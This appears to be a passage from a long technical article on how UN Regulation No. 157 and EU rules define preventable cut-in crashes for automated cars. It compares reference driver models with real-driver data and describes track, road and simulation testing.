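Under RSS, the cutting-in driver in the example would therefore be responsible, because they left a gap of 20 m when 113 m was needed. Regulation No. 157 nevertheless requires the ego vehicle to avoid the crash. The two rules are compatible because a driver who is not at fault can still have a duty to brake. But an automated car that never caused a crash by Mobileye's definition could fail the approval test.

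Ciuffo and colleagues set blame aside and used RSS to ask whether a car would avoid the crash if it started to respond when both distances became unsafe and then braked at up to 7.6 m/s². They argued that this could define preventable crashes without assumptions about human drivers, and that authorities could tighten the values as technology improved. They did not want to make the safe distance itself a requirement, because that would restrict how manufacturers design their systems. They proposed calling a crash unpreventable only if neither a validated driver model nor the RSS-based model could avoid it.

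### How much the choice of model matters

The table compares the results for the example at three gaps. The RSS column is based on the assumption that the sideways distance counts as unsafe as soon as the drift begins.

| Gap at the lane intrusion point | Formula | Japanese driver model | Fuzzy safety model | RSS, as Ciuffo and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Must avoid | Avoids, 2.5 m left | Avoids, 7 m left | Avoids, 10 m left |
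| 14.5 m | Must avoid | Crashes at 14 km/h | Avoids, almost 2 m left | Avoids, 5 m left |
| 12 m | No requirement | Crashes at 26 km/h | Just avoids | Avoids, 2 m left |

In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) tested the same four approaches on a large grid of cut-ins, varying the ego vehicle's speed from 20 to 130 km/h, the lateral speed from 0.1 to 3 m/s and the initial distance from 0 to 60 m. They implemented the formula as a driver that does nothing until 0.35 s after the lane intrusion point. The table gives the share of cut-ins that ended in a collision.

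| Model | Up to 60 km/h | 70 to 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese driver model | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| Formula in paragraph 5.2.5.2 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Fuzzy safety model | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| RSS | 5.3% | 10.4% |

The percentages show how much the standard for preventable crashes depends on the choice of model. At low speeds, the Japanese driver model has more than four times as many collisions as the fuzzy safety model, although the regulation includes both as models of the same competent and careful human. The percentages are not crash risks, because the grid gives an extreme cut-in the same weight as an ordinary one.

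Alms and colleagues found that the cruise control model from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, had the fewest collisions of all the models they ran. They attribute this partly to a flaw in the simulator, which lets the ego vehicle know about a lane change the moment it begins. Even so, they conclude from some of the regulation's examples that a simple real ALKS could do better than the regulation requires. They could not tell whether this was intentional, perhaps so that manufacturers could easily claim to exceed the rules.

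Reacting early does not always help. When the other car moves over very slowly, the ego vehicle may pass it completely if it keeps its speed. Ciuffo and colleagues found cases in which the Japanese driver model did this because it did not respond to the drift, while the RSS-based model started to brake and crashed. They regard the Japanese model's behaviour as unrealistic, since a person would probably slow down.

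### Easy, difficult and unavoidable cut-ins

Approval authorities also use the models to choose how hard the tests should be. An appendix to Regulation No. 157 gives a classification for each model.

| Class | Japanese driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Called "avoidable": braking below 5 m/s² is enough | PFS of 0.85 or less |
| Medium | No such class | PFS above 0.85 and CFS below 0.9 |
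| Difficult | Braking below 5 m/s² is not enough | CFS of 0.9 or more |
| Unavoidable | Even 7.6 m/s² is not enough | The model crashes |

The example case is on the border between avoidable and difficult for the Japanese driver model. When the modelled driver starts to brake, 13.9 m are left. Avoiding a collision would then require a deceleration of 4.4 m/s² if the brakes worked instantly, or about 5.3 m/s² with the build-up of braking included. The same cut-in is medium in the fuzzy safety model. With an initial gap of 14.5 m, it is difficult in the fuzzy safety model and unavoidable in the Japanese model.

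A cut-in's class affects what the manufacturer has to show. An authority must include tests from both the difficult and the unavoidable range, if the scenario has them. For an unavoidable cut-in, however, it can agree that the manufacturer only has to show that the system does not unreasonably change its control strategy, using documents or, if possible, a test. Ciuffo and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a driver model used this way also determines which cut-ins an automated car need not be tested on. If an authority relied on the Japanese classification alone, it might never check whether the car avoids a collision in the 14.5 m cut-in, although the formula requires it to.

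When a cut-in makes a collision unavoidable, the system must still try to reduce the risk, and it must not switch itself off just before the impact. In the 14.5 m case, the Japanese driver's braking still reduces the closing speed from 40 to 14 km/h.

The authority must also test the car against cutting-in vehicles that accelerate or brake. The formula does not cover these cases, so the authority has no numerical limit for judging these tests. Each authority may define its own method for classifying difficulty, so two authorities could approve the same car after tests of different severity.

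### Vehicles without a driver

An ALKS has a person on board who can take over, though not quickly enough to help in a cut-in. For vehicles that drive without any human supervision, such as shuttles in a fixed area, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets its own limits. They also start when the other vehicle is 30 cm inside the lane, and also require 0.72 s of visibility. The limits listed in the regulation fit the formula

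TTC = Δv / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where β is the maximum deceleration, ρ the time before emergency braking starts and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force. For most vehicles, the values are 6 m/s², 0.1 s and 0.3 s, so the fixed part is 0.25 s instead of the 0.35 s in the United Nations' rule. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, whom hard braking could throw to the floor, β is only 2.4 m/s² and τ is 0.12 s. The table converts the limits into gaps.

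| Closing speed | ALKS | Driverless vehicle, belted passengers | Driverless vehicle, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.5 m | 4.0 m | 7.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 14.2 m | 13.1 m | 27.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 29.0 m | 27.3 m | 60.5 m |

A driverless vehicle with belted passengers must therefore avoid slightly harder cut-ins than an ALKS. A driverless bus with standing passengers would not have to avoid the example case, because 20 m is less than 27.5 m.

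The limits apply in all weather. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 4 m/s², braking in the example would take 15.4 m even with no delay, which is more than the 13.1 m limit. The vehicle can comply only if it drives more slowly in the rain or reacts before the other car enters the lane.

Manufacturers may use different values if they document them and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. They must also define an overall safety target. The regulation gives an indicative target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation, which at 100 km/h is one death per billion kilometres.

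In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* removed the TTC limits for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. These systems must avoid all collisions with road users that cut in, at speeds up to 30 km/h. Under the assumptions of the 2022 formula, a car needs about 8 m to stop from 30 km/h, so it has to drive more slowly wherever someone could appear closer than that. The cut-in limits for other driverless vehicles stayed the same.

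### The newer general rules

Recent amendments to Regulation No. 157 have dealt with matters other than the cut-in formula. Supplement 3 concerned electromagnetic interference (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2024), and Supplement 4 mainly concerned lane changes by the system itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025). The working party has sent another supplement, on the use of an ALKS in several countries, for a vote in March 2027. In May 2026, Britain proposed changes to the general duty in paragraph 5.1.1 but not to the cut-in formula.

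Broader rules now exist alongside it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. They consist of Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

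The new rules differ in approach from the 14.2 m limit. When the drafts were presented in March, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Under this approach, the manufacturer decides much of what counts as a preventable cut-in, which the regulation would otherwise define, and an authority must be able to judge the manufacturer's argument. China's representative said that her country's regulation would build on the global one but add more detailed provisions.

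Manufacturers of automated lane keeping systems may be able to choose between the two regulations. A proposed Supplement 5 would exempt a system from Regulation No. 157 if an authority has already approved it under the new regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The cut-in formula would then apply only to systems seeking approval under Regulation No. 157.

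## Do the benchmark drivers behave like careful people?

Regulation No. 157 presents both of its reference drivers as competent and careful humans, but in the example case the fuzzy driver starts braking almost a second before the Japanese one, so they are unlikely to both be typical. Researchers have compared them with real drivers in ordinary highway traffic, near-crashes and crashes.

### Ordinary traffic in Germany

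*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compares the approval formula, the Japanese driver model, Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and the fuzzy safety model. Mattas and colleagues work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and had developed the fuzzy model themselves.

Mattas and colleagues used the same drone recordings of German highways as Lu and colleagues. The recordings contain no crashes, so a real driver avoided a collision in every cut-in. If a model crashes in one of them, using it as the benchmark would excuse a crash that a person prevented. Mattas and colleagues selected the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which TTC fell to 5 s or less, and replaced the following driver with each model. They excluded cases where the following driver changed lanes, because the models can only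 brake.

A model that braked all the time would pass this test. The models were therefore also run on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that drove in adjacent lanes without changing lanes, so any braking in response to the neighbour was unnecessary.

| Model | Crashes in 99 severe cut-ins | Braked in 243,897 harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in paragraph 5.2.5.2 | 14 | 0 |
| Japanese driver model | 9 | 3 |
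| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |

The formula's zero in the last column is automatic, because it ignores a vehicle until its tyre is 0.3 m past the marking.

In the cut-ins where the formula or the Japanese driver crashed, the real drivers never had to brake harder than 3 m/s², because they started slowing early. Mattas and colleagues plot the speeds of both cars in three of the recordings, and in each the driver behind began to slow gently a few seconds before the other car reached the marking. The formula and the Japanese driver do little or nothing until the situation is urgent, then brake hard. This is the main argument for the fuzzy model, which avoided the same crashes without braking harder than 4 m/s².

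The Japanese driver's nine crashes may be partly due to how the paper modelled it. The regulation gives this driver 0.4 s to perceive the risk, but the paper instead uses the time the other car takes to move 0.72 m sideways. The two match only at a lateral speed of 1.8 m/s. At the example's 1.0 m/s, perception takes 0.72 s, about 0.3 s longer than in the regulation.

The fuzzy model braked unnecessarily in 6.5% of the harmless pairs. The vehicles were in view for only about 14 s on average, so it reacted needlessly to each neighbouring vehicle at least once every four minutes or so. Most of this braking was mild, and the model braked hard less often than the real drivers, who slowed at some point in 78% of the pairs for various reasons. RSS braked far less often but much harder, in one case cutting the car's speed by 90 km/h.

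Much of this comes from the fuzzy model's lateral check, which sets no limit on how far in the future a predicted collision may be. At the speeds in the example and a gap of 100 m, passing takes about ten seconds, so even a sideways drift of 0.17 m/s counts as a risk. Jokhio and colleagues' drivers drifted faster than that a tenth of the time without changing lanes. The model would brake at up to 3.5 m/s² while the drift lasted. The version in the paper may react slightly more readily than the one in the regulation, because its parameter table gives comfortable braking as 3 m/s² instead of 4, which lengthens the model's safe distance.

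The proposal to amend Regulation No. 157 included the fuzzy model on the basis of this comparison. Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that they did not calibrate the parameters.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes in the United States

The regulation uses the models to judge emergencies, which are rare in recordings of everyday driving. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, therefore tested both reference drivers on near-crashes, in which someone avoided an imminent collision. The events come from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years, using cameras, radar and other sensors in their cars.

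A search of the database found 685 cut-in events, three of which were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51. It dropped those that happened at very low speed, those that were not really unsafe, and those in which the driver was distracted or steered instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues removed another 13, mostly because the video was too poor or something hid part of the other car, which left 38.

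For each event, they reconstructed the cutting-in vehicle's path by drawing a box around it in the video, and corrected the distances with radar where they could. They then found the first moment when the real driver slowed at 0.2 m/s² or more, deleted everything the driver did afterwards and let the ego vehicle carry on at constant speed. Each model took over from there, while the cutting-in vehicle repeated its original movement.

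With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. In the other 14, the cars would have missed each other anyway, so those events don't test whether a model can prevent a crash.

| | Japanese driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Median start of braking, compared with the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 events | 28 events |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 events | 10 events |
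| Braked later and crashed | 3 events | None |
| Did not brake | 4 events | None |

The median for the Japanese driver covers only the 34 events in which it braked. Half a second matters in a cut-in because the gap in the example shrinks by 5.6 m while the driver waits. The crash share of 13% (three of 24 events) is less certain, since with so few events the true share could plausibly be from 4 to 31%.

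All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways relatively fast. The Japanese driver model lets the other car drift 0.375 m, then takes a fixed 1.15 s to start braking. By then, a car with a lateral speed of v has moved 0.375 m + 1.15 s · v. In the example the cars begin to overlap after 1.7 m of sideways movement, so at any lateral speed above about 1.15 m/s the modelled driver starts to brake only when the other car is already in its path. A person who notices a fast swerve usually reacts faster, but the model's delay stays the same.

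Failing to brake was harmless in the four events where it happened. In three of them, TTC was still above the model's 2 s threshold when the driver was ready to brake, and it then rose because the other car accelerated. In the fourth, the ego vehicle was already passing the other car.

The fuzzy driver started braking more than 2 s before the real driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. But the other car was typically 0.30 m short of the lane marking when the fuzzy driver started to brake, close to the 0.23 m for the real drivers. The Japanese driver typically waited until the car was 0.24 m past the marking. Olleja and colleagues infer that the fuzzy model often responds to small sideways movements well before the lane change begins.

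The measured delays depend on what counts as the start of braking. A real driver's reaction time ended when deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², which can happen when the driver merely lifts off the accelerator. The Japanese driver's 0.75 s delay includes moving the foot to the brake pedal. This difference in definition does not affect the three crashes, but it probably explains some of the half-second lag, and the fuzzy driver's lead over people may be larger than 0.7 s.

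Olleja and colleagues also discuss whether their drivers were typical. Two thirds were under 35, compared with a third of licensed drivers in the United States, and inexperienced drivers tend to notice hazards later. Other effects work in the opposite direction, because the study found events partly by looking for hard braking, so it may have missed drivers who never reacted, and the earlier project had excluded distracted drivers.

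Because only near-crashes were chosen, the real drivers avoided a crash every time, perhaps some by luck. Even a model that matched people perfectly on average might therefore crash in a few of these events. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so drivers evidently avoid crashing in almost all conflicts of this kind, and luck is unlikely to explain much of the Japanese driver's record.

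### Forty-eight crashes from Volvo's database

Near-crashes cannot show whether a model would do better than drivers who crashed. Solin (2025), in *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, replayed 48 real crashes from Volvo Cars' accident database. In 13 of them, which Solin calls frontal, the cutting-in vehicle was completely ahead of the ego vehicle when it started to move over, and the front of the ego vehicle hit it. In most of the other 35, the cutting-in vehicle never got in front.

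Solin tested the two reference drivers and a simplified automated driving function from the European research project Hi-Drive. For comparison, an idealised model braked at 9.8 m/s² from the first visible sign of the lane change. No real system could do this, so its result is the upper limit of what braking alone could achieve. Solin excluded events in which a model braked more than a second before the cut-in began, because slowing down early for an unrelated reason can also prevent the collision.

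| Model | Frontal crashes avoided | Frontal events excluded | Other crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese driver model | 5 of 13 | 0 | 0 of 33 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 9 of 11 | 2 | 0 of 35 |
| Hi-Drive function | 10 of 10 | 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Idealised braking | 13 of 13 | 0 | 26 of 35 |

Even if the two excluded events count as failures, the fuzzy driver avoided nine frontal crashes and the Japanese driver five. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two avoidance rates overlap slightly (52 to 95% for the fuzzy driver and 18 to 65% for the Japanese driver).

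Solin leaves open whether the Japanese driver does too badly, the fuzzy driver too well, or both. It is not possible to tell from the crashes because little is known about the people in them. A careful driver ought to avoid many crashes that tired or distracted drivers have, so avoiding nine out of eleven is not in itself a sign of excessive caution.

The last column of the table matters more for regulation than the thesis suggests. Neither reference driver reacts to a vehicle that is not ahead of it, so both would make no attempt to avoid 35 of these 48 crashes and would class them as unpreventable. Idealised braking prevented 26 of the 35. More realistic braking, gentle for 0.75 s and then at 0.9 g, still prevented 17. These figures overstate what braking could achieve, because Solin marked the start of each lane change knowing how it would end, and the simulation had no following traffic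 that might have hit a hard-braking car. An attentive person would have prevented fewer crashes, but probably some.

### What should "competent and careful" mean?

A benchmark that reacts too late allows crashes that people avoid. Olleja and colleagues warn that an automated car could match the Japanese driver and still crash where humans do not. The formula in paragraph 5.2.5.2 does not prevent this, because in the German recordings it allowed even more crashes than the Japanese driver did.

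A benchmark driver can also brake too early. Suppose a car 50 m ahead, at the example's speeds, drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s for 0.6 s and then stops drifting. A careful person would probably ignore this 0.3 m movement, but the fuzzy driver briefly brakes at up to 4 m/s² and loses about 2 m/s. If the car then suddenly swerves in, the closing speed is 9 m/s instead of 11 m/s, so braking takes a third less distance. The fuzzy driver could therefore avoid a crash that a careful person could not, and the regulation would class that crash as preventable. Olleja and colleagues describe this kind of case and conclude that the benchmark could demand more of an automated car than any human can do.

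They also fear that a car which brakes whenever the fuzzy driver does would annoy its passengers and surprise the traffic behind it.

Mattas and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. Their models classify situations as preventable or unpreventable, and no car has to drive like them. A manufacturer may use any control strategy at least as safe as the reference. On this view, unnecessary braking in a simulation harms nobody, and it matters more that the model avoids every crash that people avoid.

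This defence deals with the discomfort but not with the swerve after a harmless drift, where early braking changes the classification itself. It also assumes that developers keep the two roles apart. Olleja points out in the 2026 doctoral thesis that the regulation offers the models only as "guidance" without explaining what that means, so developers may treat beating the model as proof that a system is good enough.

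A late benchmark seems the more serious of the two errors for safety, because a car that crashes more than people do can pass it. An early benchmark may keep an adequate car off the road or make its approval harder. Olleja takes this problem seriously too, because overly strict targets may delay systems that would otherwise be considered safe enough.

The phrase "competent and careful" does not specify which drivers to copy. Averages are a poor guide because the average driver may not be careful. Olleja suggests asking test drivers to drive carefully, or choosing a high percentile of recorded behaviour, such as the 80th. Percentiles become very strict when a regulator combines them. If a fifth of drivers meet the standard on one measure and a fifth meet it on another, unrelated measure, only one driver in 25 meets both.

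It is also unclear whose driving the Japanese model is based on. Mattas and colleagues write that its developers took the parameters from extensive observations. Olleja believes the parameters come from a small group of people in a Japanese driving simulator, with no evidence that they were especially competent or careful. The regulation does not explain the values.

### Proposed improvements

Olleja and colleagues want both models to include a measure of how urgent the sideways movement is, such as the other car's lateral speed or the time until it reaches the ego vehicle's path. The Japanese driver could then react sooner to a fast swerve, and the fuzzy driver could wait when a collision is still many seconds away.

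A lateral speed threshold would help the Japanese driver more than the fuzzy driver. In the smooth 5 s lane change described earlier, a threshold of 0.15 m/s detects the start 0.8 s before the car leaves the 0.375 m zone. This would more than make up for the Japanese driver's median lag, but it would cause some false alarms. It would do little for the fuzzy driver, which at a gap of 100 m already does not react to lateral speeds below 0.17 m/s.

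Another proposal is to base the benchmark on the limits of what drivers find comfortable. A person who can still avoid a collision by braking gently may feel no need to act yet. If 3 m/s² is the limit of comfort, a driver in the example has to be braking by about 1.1 s after the drift begins, later than the fuzzy driver and earlier than the Japanese driver. The limit is hard to find because people in normal traffic usually settle for what is good enough, so their recorded behaviour does not show how much they would tolerate. Olleja argues that researchers would need experiments designed to find out.

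In 2024, researchers at Waymo published a different kind of benchmark called NIEON (non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict). The modelled driver starts to react when events depart from what an experienced driver would expect. This gives a reasoned starting point for the reaction time, but according to Olleja it measures surprise, not urgency. A car moving over from two lanes away, for example, may be neither surprising nor urgent. NIEON is also superhuman because its driver is always watching the conflict, so requiring automated systems to match it could keep useful ones off the road.

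That assumption is more unrealistic in some situations than in others. In one of the studies in Olleja's thesis, drivers following another car rarely looked away from the road once TTC fell below about 3 to 5 s. But a cutting-in vehicle comes from the next lane, so a driver watching the car ahead or checking a mirror may still miss the start of the cut-in.

Future reference drivers could also steer, which neither current one can do. Researchers would have to check them against crashes and against the near-crashes in which people steered, which the American study left out. Olleja and colleagues consider crashes essential because near-crashes include only situations that people managed, and so cannot show the limits of human ability.

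## How do automated cars perform in cut-in tests?

Companies that develop automated cars have disclosed little about how they test them, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Most public results on cut-ins therefore come from researchers and consumer organisations. Many of these results concern driver assistance, which a person must supervise, rather than the automated systems that Regulation No. 157 covers.

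### Staging a cut-in on a track

The ego vehicle may hit the cutting-in vehicle in a hard test, so testers usually use a soft dummy car on a flat, motorised platform. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The platform is low enough for a real car to drive over it and sturdy enough to survive the impact. Both vehicles carry precise satellite positioning, which lets the platform respond to the ego vehicle's movements. The ego vehicle receives no signals from the test equipment, so it must detect the dummy with its own sensors.

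UN Regulation No. 157 also allows an ordinary production car or a driverless robotised vehicle as the target. A dummy must look like a real car to the tested system's sensors. Testers may also imitate vehicles with weak radar echoes, such as those with plastic or carbon-fibre bodies.

Timing is difficult because an automated car chooses its own speed, so the tester can't start both vehicles on a fixed schedule. In the example case, the dummy has to hold 90 km/h and start to drift when the ego vehicle is 32.8 m behind it at 130 km/h. If the dummy starts to drift 0.1 s late, the gap at the lane intrusion point is 1.1 m shorter than planned. At a planned gap of 20 m, this only raises the required deceleration from 3.1 to 3.3 m/s². But 14.2 m is the shortest gap at which the approval formula requires the ego vehicle to avoid a crash, so a late start can turn a test planned slightly above that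 limit into one where the car is no longer required to avoid a crash. The same can happen if the ego vehicle drives 1 km/h too fast, because the limit rises to 14.8 m.

The platform has to stop adjusting to the ego vehicle before the dummy starts to drift. Otherwise, the dummy would still be 20 m ahead at the lane intrusion point even if the system had slowed at the first sign of the cut-in, and the system would gain no distance by reacting early. Early braking also lengthens the TTC measured at that point, so to compare two cars fairly, testers need the TTC that each would have had without reacting.

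Other conditions have to stay the same from run to run. Regulation No. 157 requires the approval authority to record the test parameters so that others can repeat the setup. The manufacturer and the authority agree on the vehicle's load, which may not change once testing begins. The *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* from ASEAN NCAP, the consumer crash-test programme for Southeast Asia, calls for a dry, flat road at least 500 m long, with a friction coefficient of at least 0.7 and lanes 3.50 to 3.75 m wide.

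These minimum values limit what a test can show. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car can brake at up to 6.9 m/s², which is enough for the 6 m/s² in the approval formula but not for the 7.6 m/s² in the Japanese driver model. A 500 m road is long enough for the emergency part of the example, in which the ego vehicle travels about 120 m from the time the other car starts to drift until their speeds match. But restoring a 45 m gap afterwards takes about another 700 m, so a test on such a short road can't show whether the system drops back smoothly or brakes more than it needs to.

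### What the regulation asks the tester to vary

Regulation No. 157 does not prescribe a particular cut-in. The authority chooses the speeds and gaps, but it has to vary at least the following:

- TTC, gap and closing speed, covering both avoidable and unavoidable collisions
- the cutting-in vehicle's motion along the road, which must include constant speed, accelerating and braking
- its lateral speed and lateral acceleration
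- the type of vehicle, with a motorcycle as well as a car if a standardised motorcycle dummy is available and safe to use

A motorcycle differs from a car in the timing of its cut-in as well as its size. In the middle of a 3.5 m lane, its front tyre is 1.75 m from the marking, so at 1.0 m/s it takes 2.05 s to reach the lane intrusion point, compared with 1.15 s for the car in the example. But riders often keep to one side of the lane. If the tyre starts 0.4 m from the marking, the motorcycle reaches the intrusion point in 0.7 s at the same speed, just under the 0.72 s of visible movement required for the approval formula to apply.

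After the track tests, the authority must test the car in ordinary traffic on public roads. The route must include vehicles merging from an entry lane, and light, heavy and free-flowing traffic if the system is meant to operate in them. Any changes to the car's appearance must be small so that other drivers don't behave differently around it.

At the rates in Lu and colleagues' German recordings, a 300 km drive will include about nine unstaged cut-ins within 30 m, three of them within 10 m, with the distance measured when the other vehicle starts to move sideways. Almost all of them will be harmless, so the drive can show whether the automated car brakes needlessly but is unlikely to test its emergency braking.

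### The role of simulation

Track tests can cover only a few of the possible cut-ins. At ten runs an hour, 1,000 cases would take 100 hours, and a motorised dummy cannot reproduce every kind of driver. In TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024), research manager Joke Welten says that practical tests cannot replicate all driving scenarios for systems like an automated lane keeping system (ALKS). TNO's method builds scenarios from recorded driving and checks how complete and representative they are.

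Regulation No. 157 allows simulation, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a road. The manufacturer must show which scenarios its simulator is valid for and how well the results match physical tests. The authority may check the simulator against its own track results. But simulation must not replace the track and road tests.

Dividing the tests between simulation and the track makes sense because the two methods have different weaknesses. A simulator can run thousands of cut-ins, but it may model the brakes, tyres or sensors incorrectly. A track test uses the real car but covers only the cases the tester has time to run. If the two agree in 20 cases spread over the parameter ranges, that is reasonable evidence that the simulation is also accurate for the cases in between. It is weaker evidence for cases outside those ranges, where the dangerous cut-ins often are.

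Liu and colleagues combined the two methods at Mcity. A real car drove on the empty track while a computer simulated traffic that reacted to it. The car could crash into the virtual vehicles without damage. The researchers gave the car's software the exact position of every vehicle instead of using its sensors, so the test covered decisions, braking and steering, but not detection.

### Checking the difficulty classes on the track

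In June 2026, researchers from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Hungarian partners published a test campaign on cut-ins (Vass, Mattas and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether the fuzzy safety model, one of the two reference drivers in Regulation No. 157, correctly sorts preventable cut-ins by difficulty. They report that the tests are feasible and that the model's difficulty classes work, and they recommend using the model to plan and analyse cut-in tests beyond the regulation.

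If the difficulty classes worked, an authority could cover a wide range of cut-ins with few runs. At the speeds in the example, the fuzzy model rates a gap of 120 m at the lane intrusion point as easy, 20 m as medium, 14.5 m as difficult and 8 m as unavoidable. Four runs at those gaps would cover each class, whereas four evenly spaced gaps between 8 and 120 m could easily miss the difficult class, which is only a few metres wide.

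The campaign does not settle the dispute over which crashes the model should classify as preventable. A model can rank cut-ins correctly from easy to hard and still set a standard higher than a careful driver could meet, which is the objection Olleja and colleagues raised. The Joint Research Centre also developed the model, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

### An automated car in 36 city cut-ins

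Liu and colleagues assessed one automated system in more detail. They argue that a third party should test automated cars without knowing how the software works, much as an examiner tests a learner driver. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system meant to drive without supervision within its permitted conditions, in a simulated copy of Mcity with a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h).

Researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of traffic recordings. Two values define each test case: the gap and the speed difference when the other car starts to move sideways. That car keeps a constant speed and follows a sine-shaped path into the lane. The researchers calculated the required deceleration for every combination and compared it with how hard human drivers had braked in real cut-ins.

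| Risk class | Required deceleration compared with human braking | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Within the gentlest 20% | No |
| Low | Between the gentlest 20% and the hardest 10% | Yes |
| Medium | Within the hardest 10%, but not the hardest 1% | Yes |
| High | Within the hardest 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Beyond anything observed | No |

Such classes depend on how hard people braked rather than on what a car can do. If drivers responding to cut-ins brake as gently as those in Kruber and colleagues' highway recordings, a high-risk class based on such data would start at a braking level that any car can easily reach. The scheme also leaves out infeasible cases, whereas Regulation No. 157 covers unavoidable collisions.

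Liu and colleagues drew 36 cases, with more from the high-risk class, and ran each three times. The automated car did not collide in any of the 108 runs. The table compares its behavior with that of human drivers as the other car cut in, with percentages converted to numbers of runs.

| Behaviour | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much more cautious than normal | 85 | 79% |
| More cautious | 3 | 3% |
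| Normal | 2 | 2% |
| Less cautious | 15 | 14% |
| Much less cautious | 3 | 3% |

The car over-reacted in 81% of the runs and behaved normally in only two. Afterwards, it returned to normal driving about as quickly as people do. The lack of collisions is therefore less impressive, because a car that brakes too much in most cut-ins will avoid most crashes but may surprise the driver behind.

The number of cases also limits the conclusion. A system that failed 8% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of passing 36 in a row. Repeating each case three times only partly helps with software that does not always react the same way. A car that crashes in one of every ten attempts at a particular cut-in has a 73% chance of completing three attempts without crashing.

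The same software failed eight of the 14 skills in the assessment. It crashed in 71% of the runs in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. On a longer simulated route with ordinary traffic and occasional aggressive drivers, Liu and colleagues estimated one crash every 330 miles (530 km) after correcting for the extra danger, about 1,000 times the human rate. A good cut-in result is therefore weak evidence of how well a car drives in other situations. A car can handle most cut-ins by braking in its own lane, but braking may not be enough to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

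One weakness they found was that the software did not yield to aggressive drivers from a lower-priority lane until those drivers had entered its path, which led to several crashes at roundabouts. A car that behaved this way on a highway would be a reactive system, like the one Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues compared with a predictive system.

The cut-in result does not transfer to highways. At 48 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops within 15 m, so it can avoid a vehicle that cuts in 20 m ahead even if that vehicle stops instantly. At 130 km/h, a car braking at the same rate needs 109 m to stop. The software also received exact positions instead of sensor data.

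Zhao and colleagues, also from Michigan, had earlier applied importance sampling to cut-ins. Liu and colleagues extend the same idea to whole trips and add the pass-or-fail tests.

They also tested a real Tesla Model 3 on a track using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. It passed all ten cases at about 32 km/h. The tests involved a car turning left across its path and a pedestrian crossing the road, not a cut-in.

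### Consumer tests in Europe and Britain

Euro NCAP tests driver assistance with staged cut-ins. *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), a summary by Humanetics, which makes the platforms used at Mcity, lists two. In one, the car under test drives at 50 km/h and the dummy at 10 km/h, with a time to collision of 0 s. In the other, the car drives at 120 km/h and the dummy at 70 km/h, with a time to collision of 1.5 s.

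A TTC of 0 s means that the cars touch, so it can't be the value at the start of the test. It makes sense as the TTC at the end of the lane change if the car under test doesn't react. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues described their French track tests in this way and used the same speeds of 50 and 10 km/h. Both cases in the table use this reading and a dummy that crosses a 3.5 m lane at a steady 1.0 m/s.

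| | 50 against 10 km/h | 120 against 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the drift begins | 39 m | 69 m |
| Gap at the lane intrusion point | 26 m | 53 m |
| TTC at the lane intrusion point | 2.4 s | 3.9 s |
| Required deceleration at that point | 2.4 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| TTC limit in Regulation No. 157 | 1.3 s | 1.5 s |

On these assumptions, both cut-ins are easier than the example case, and the highway version is the easier one despite its higher speeds. If the 1.5 s TTC applied at the lane intrusion point instead, the highway version would need braking of 4.6 m/s² and lie almost exactly on the regulation's limit. A TTC is therefore hard to interpret unless the protocol states when it applies. The hardest French version had a TTC 1.5 s shorter than Euro NCAP's first case.

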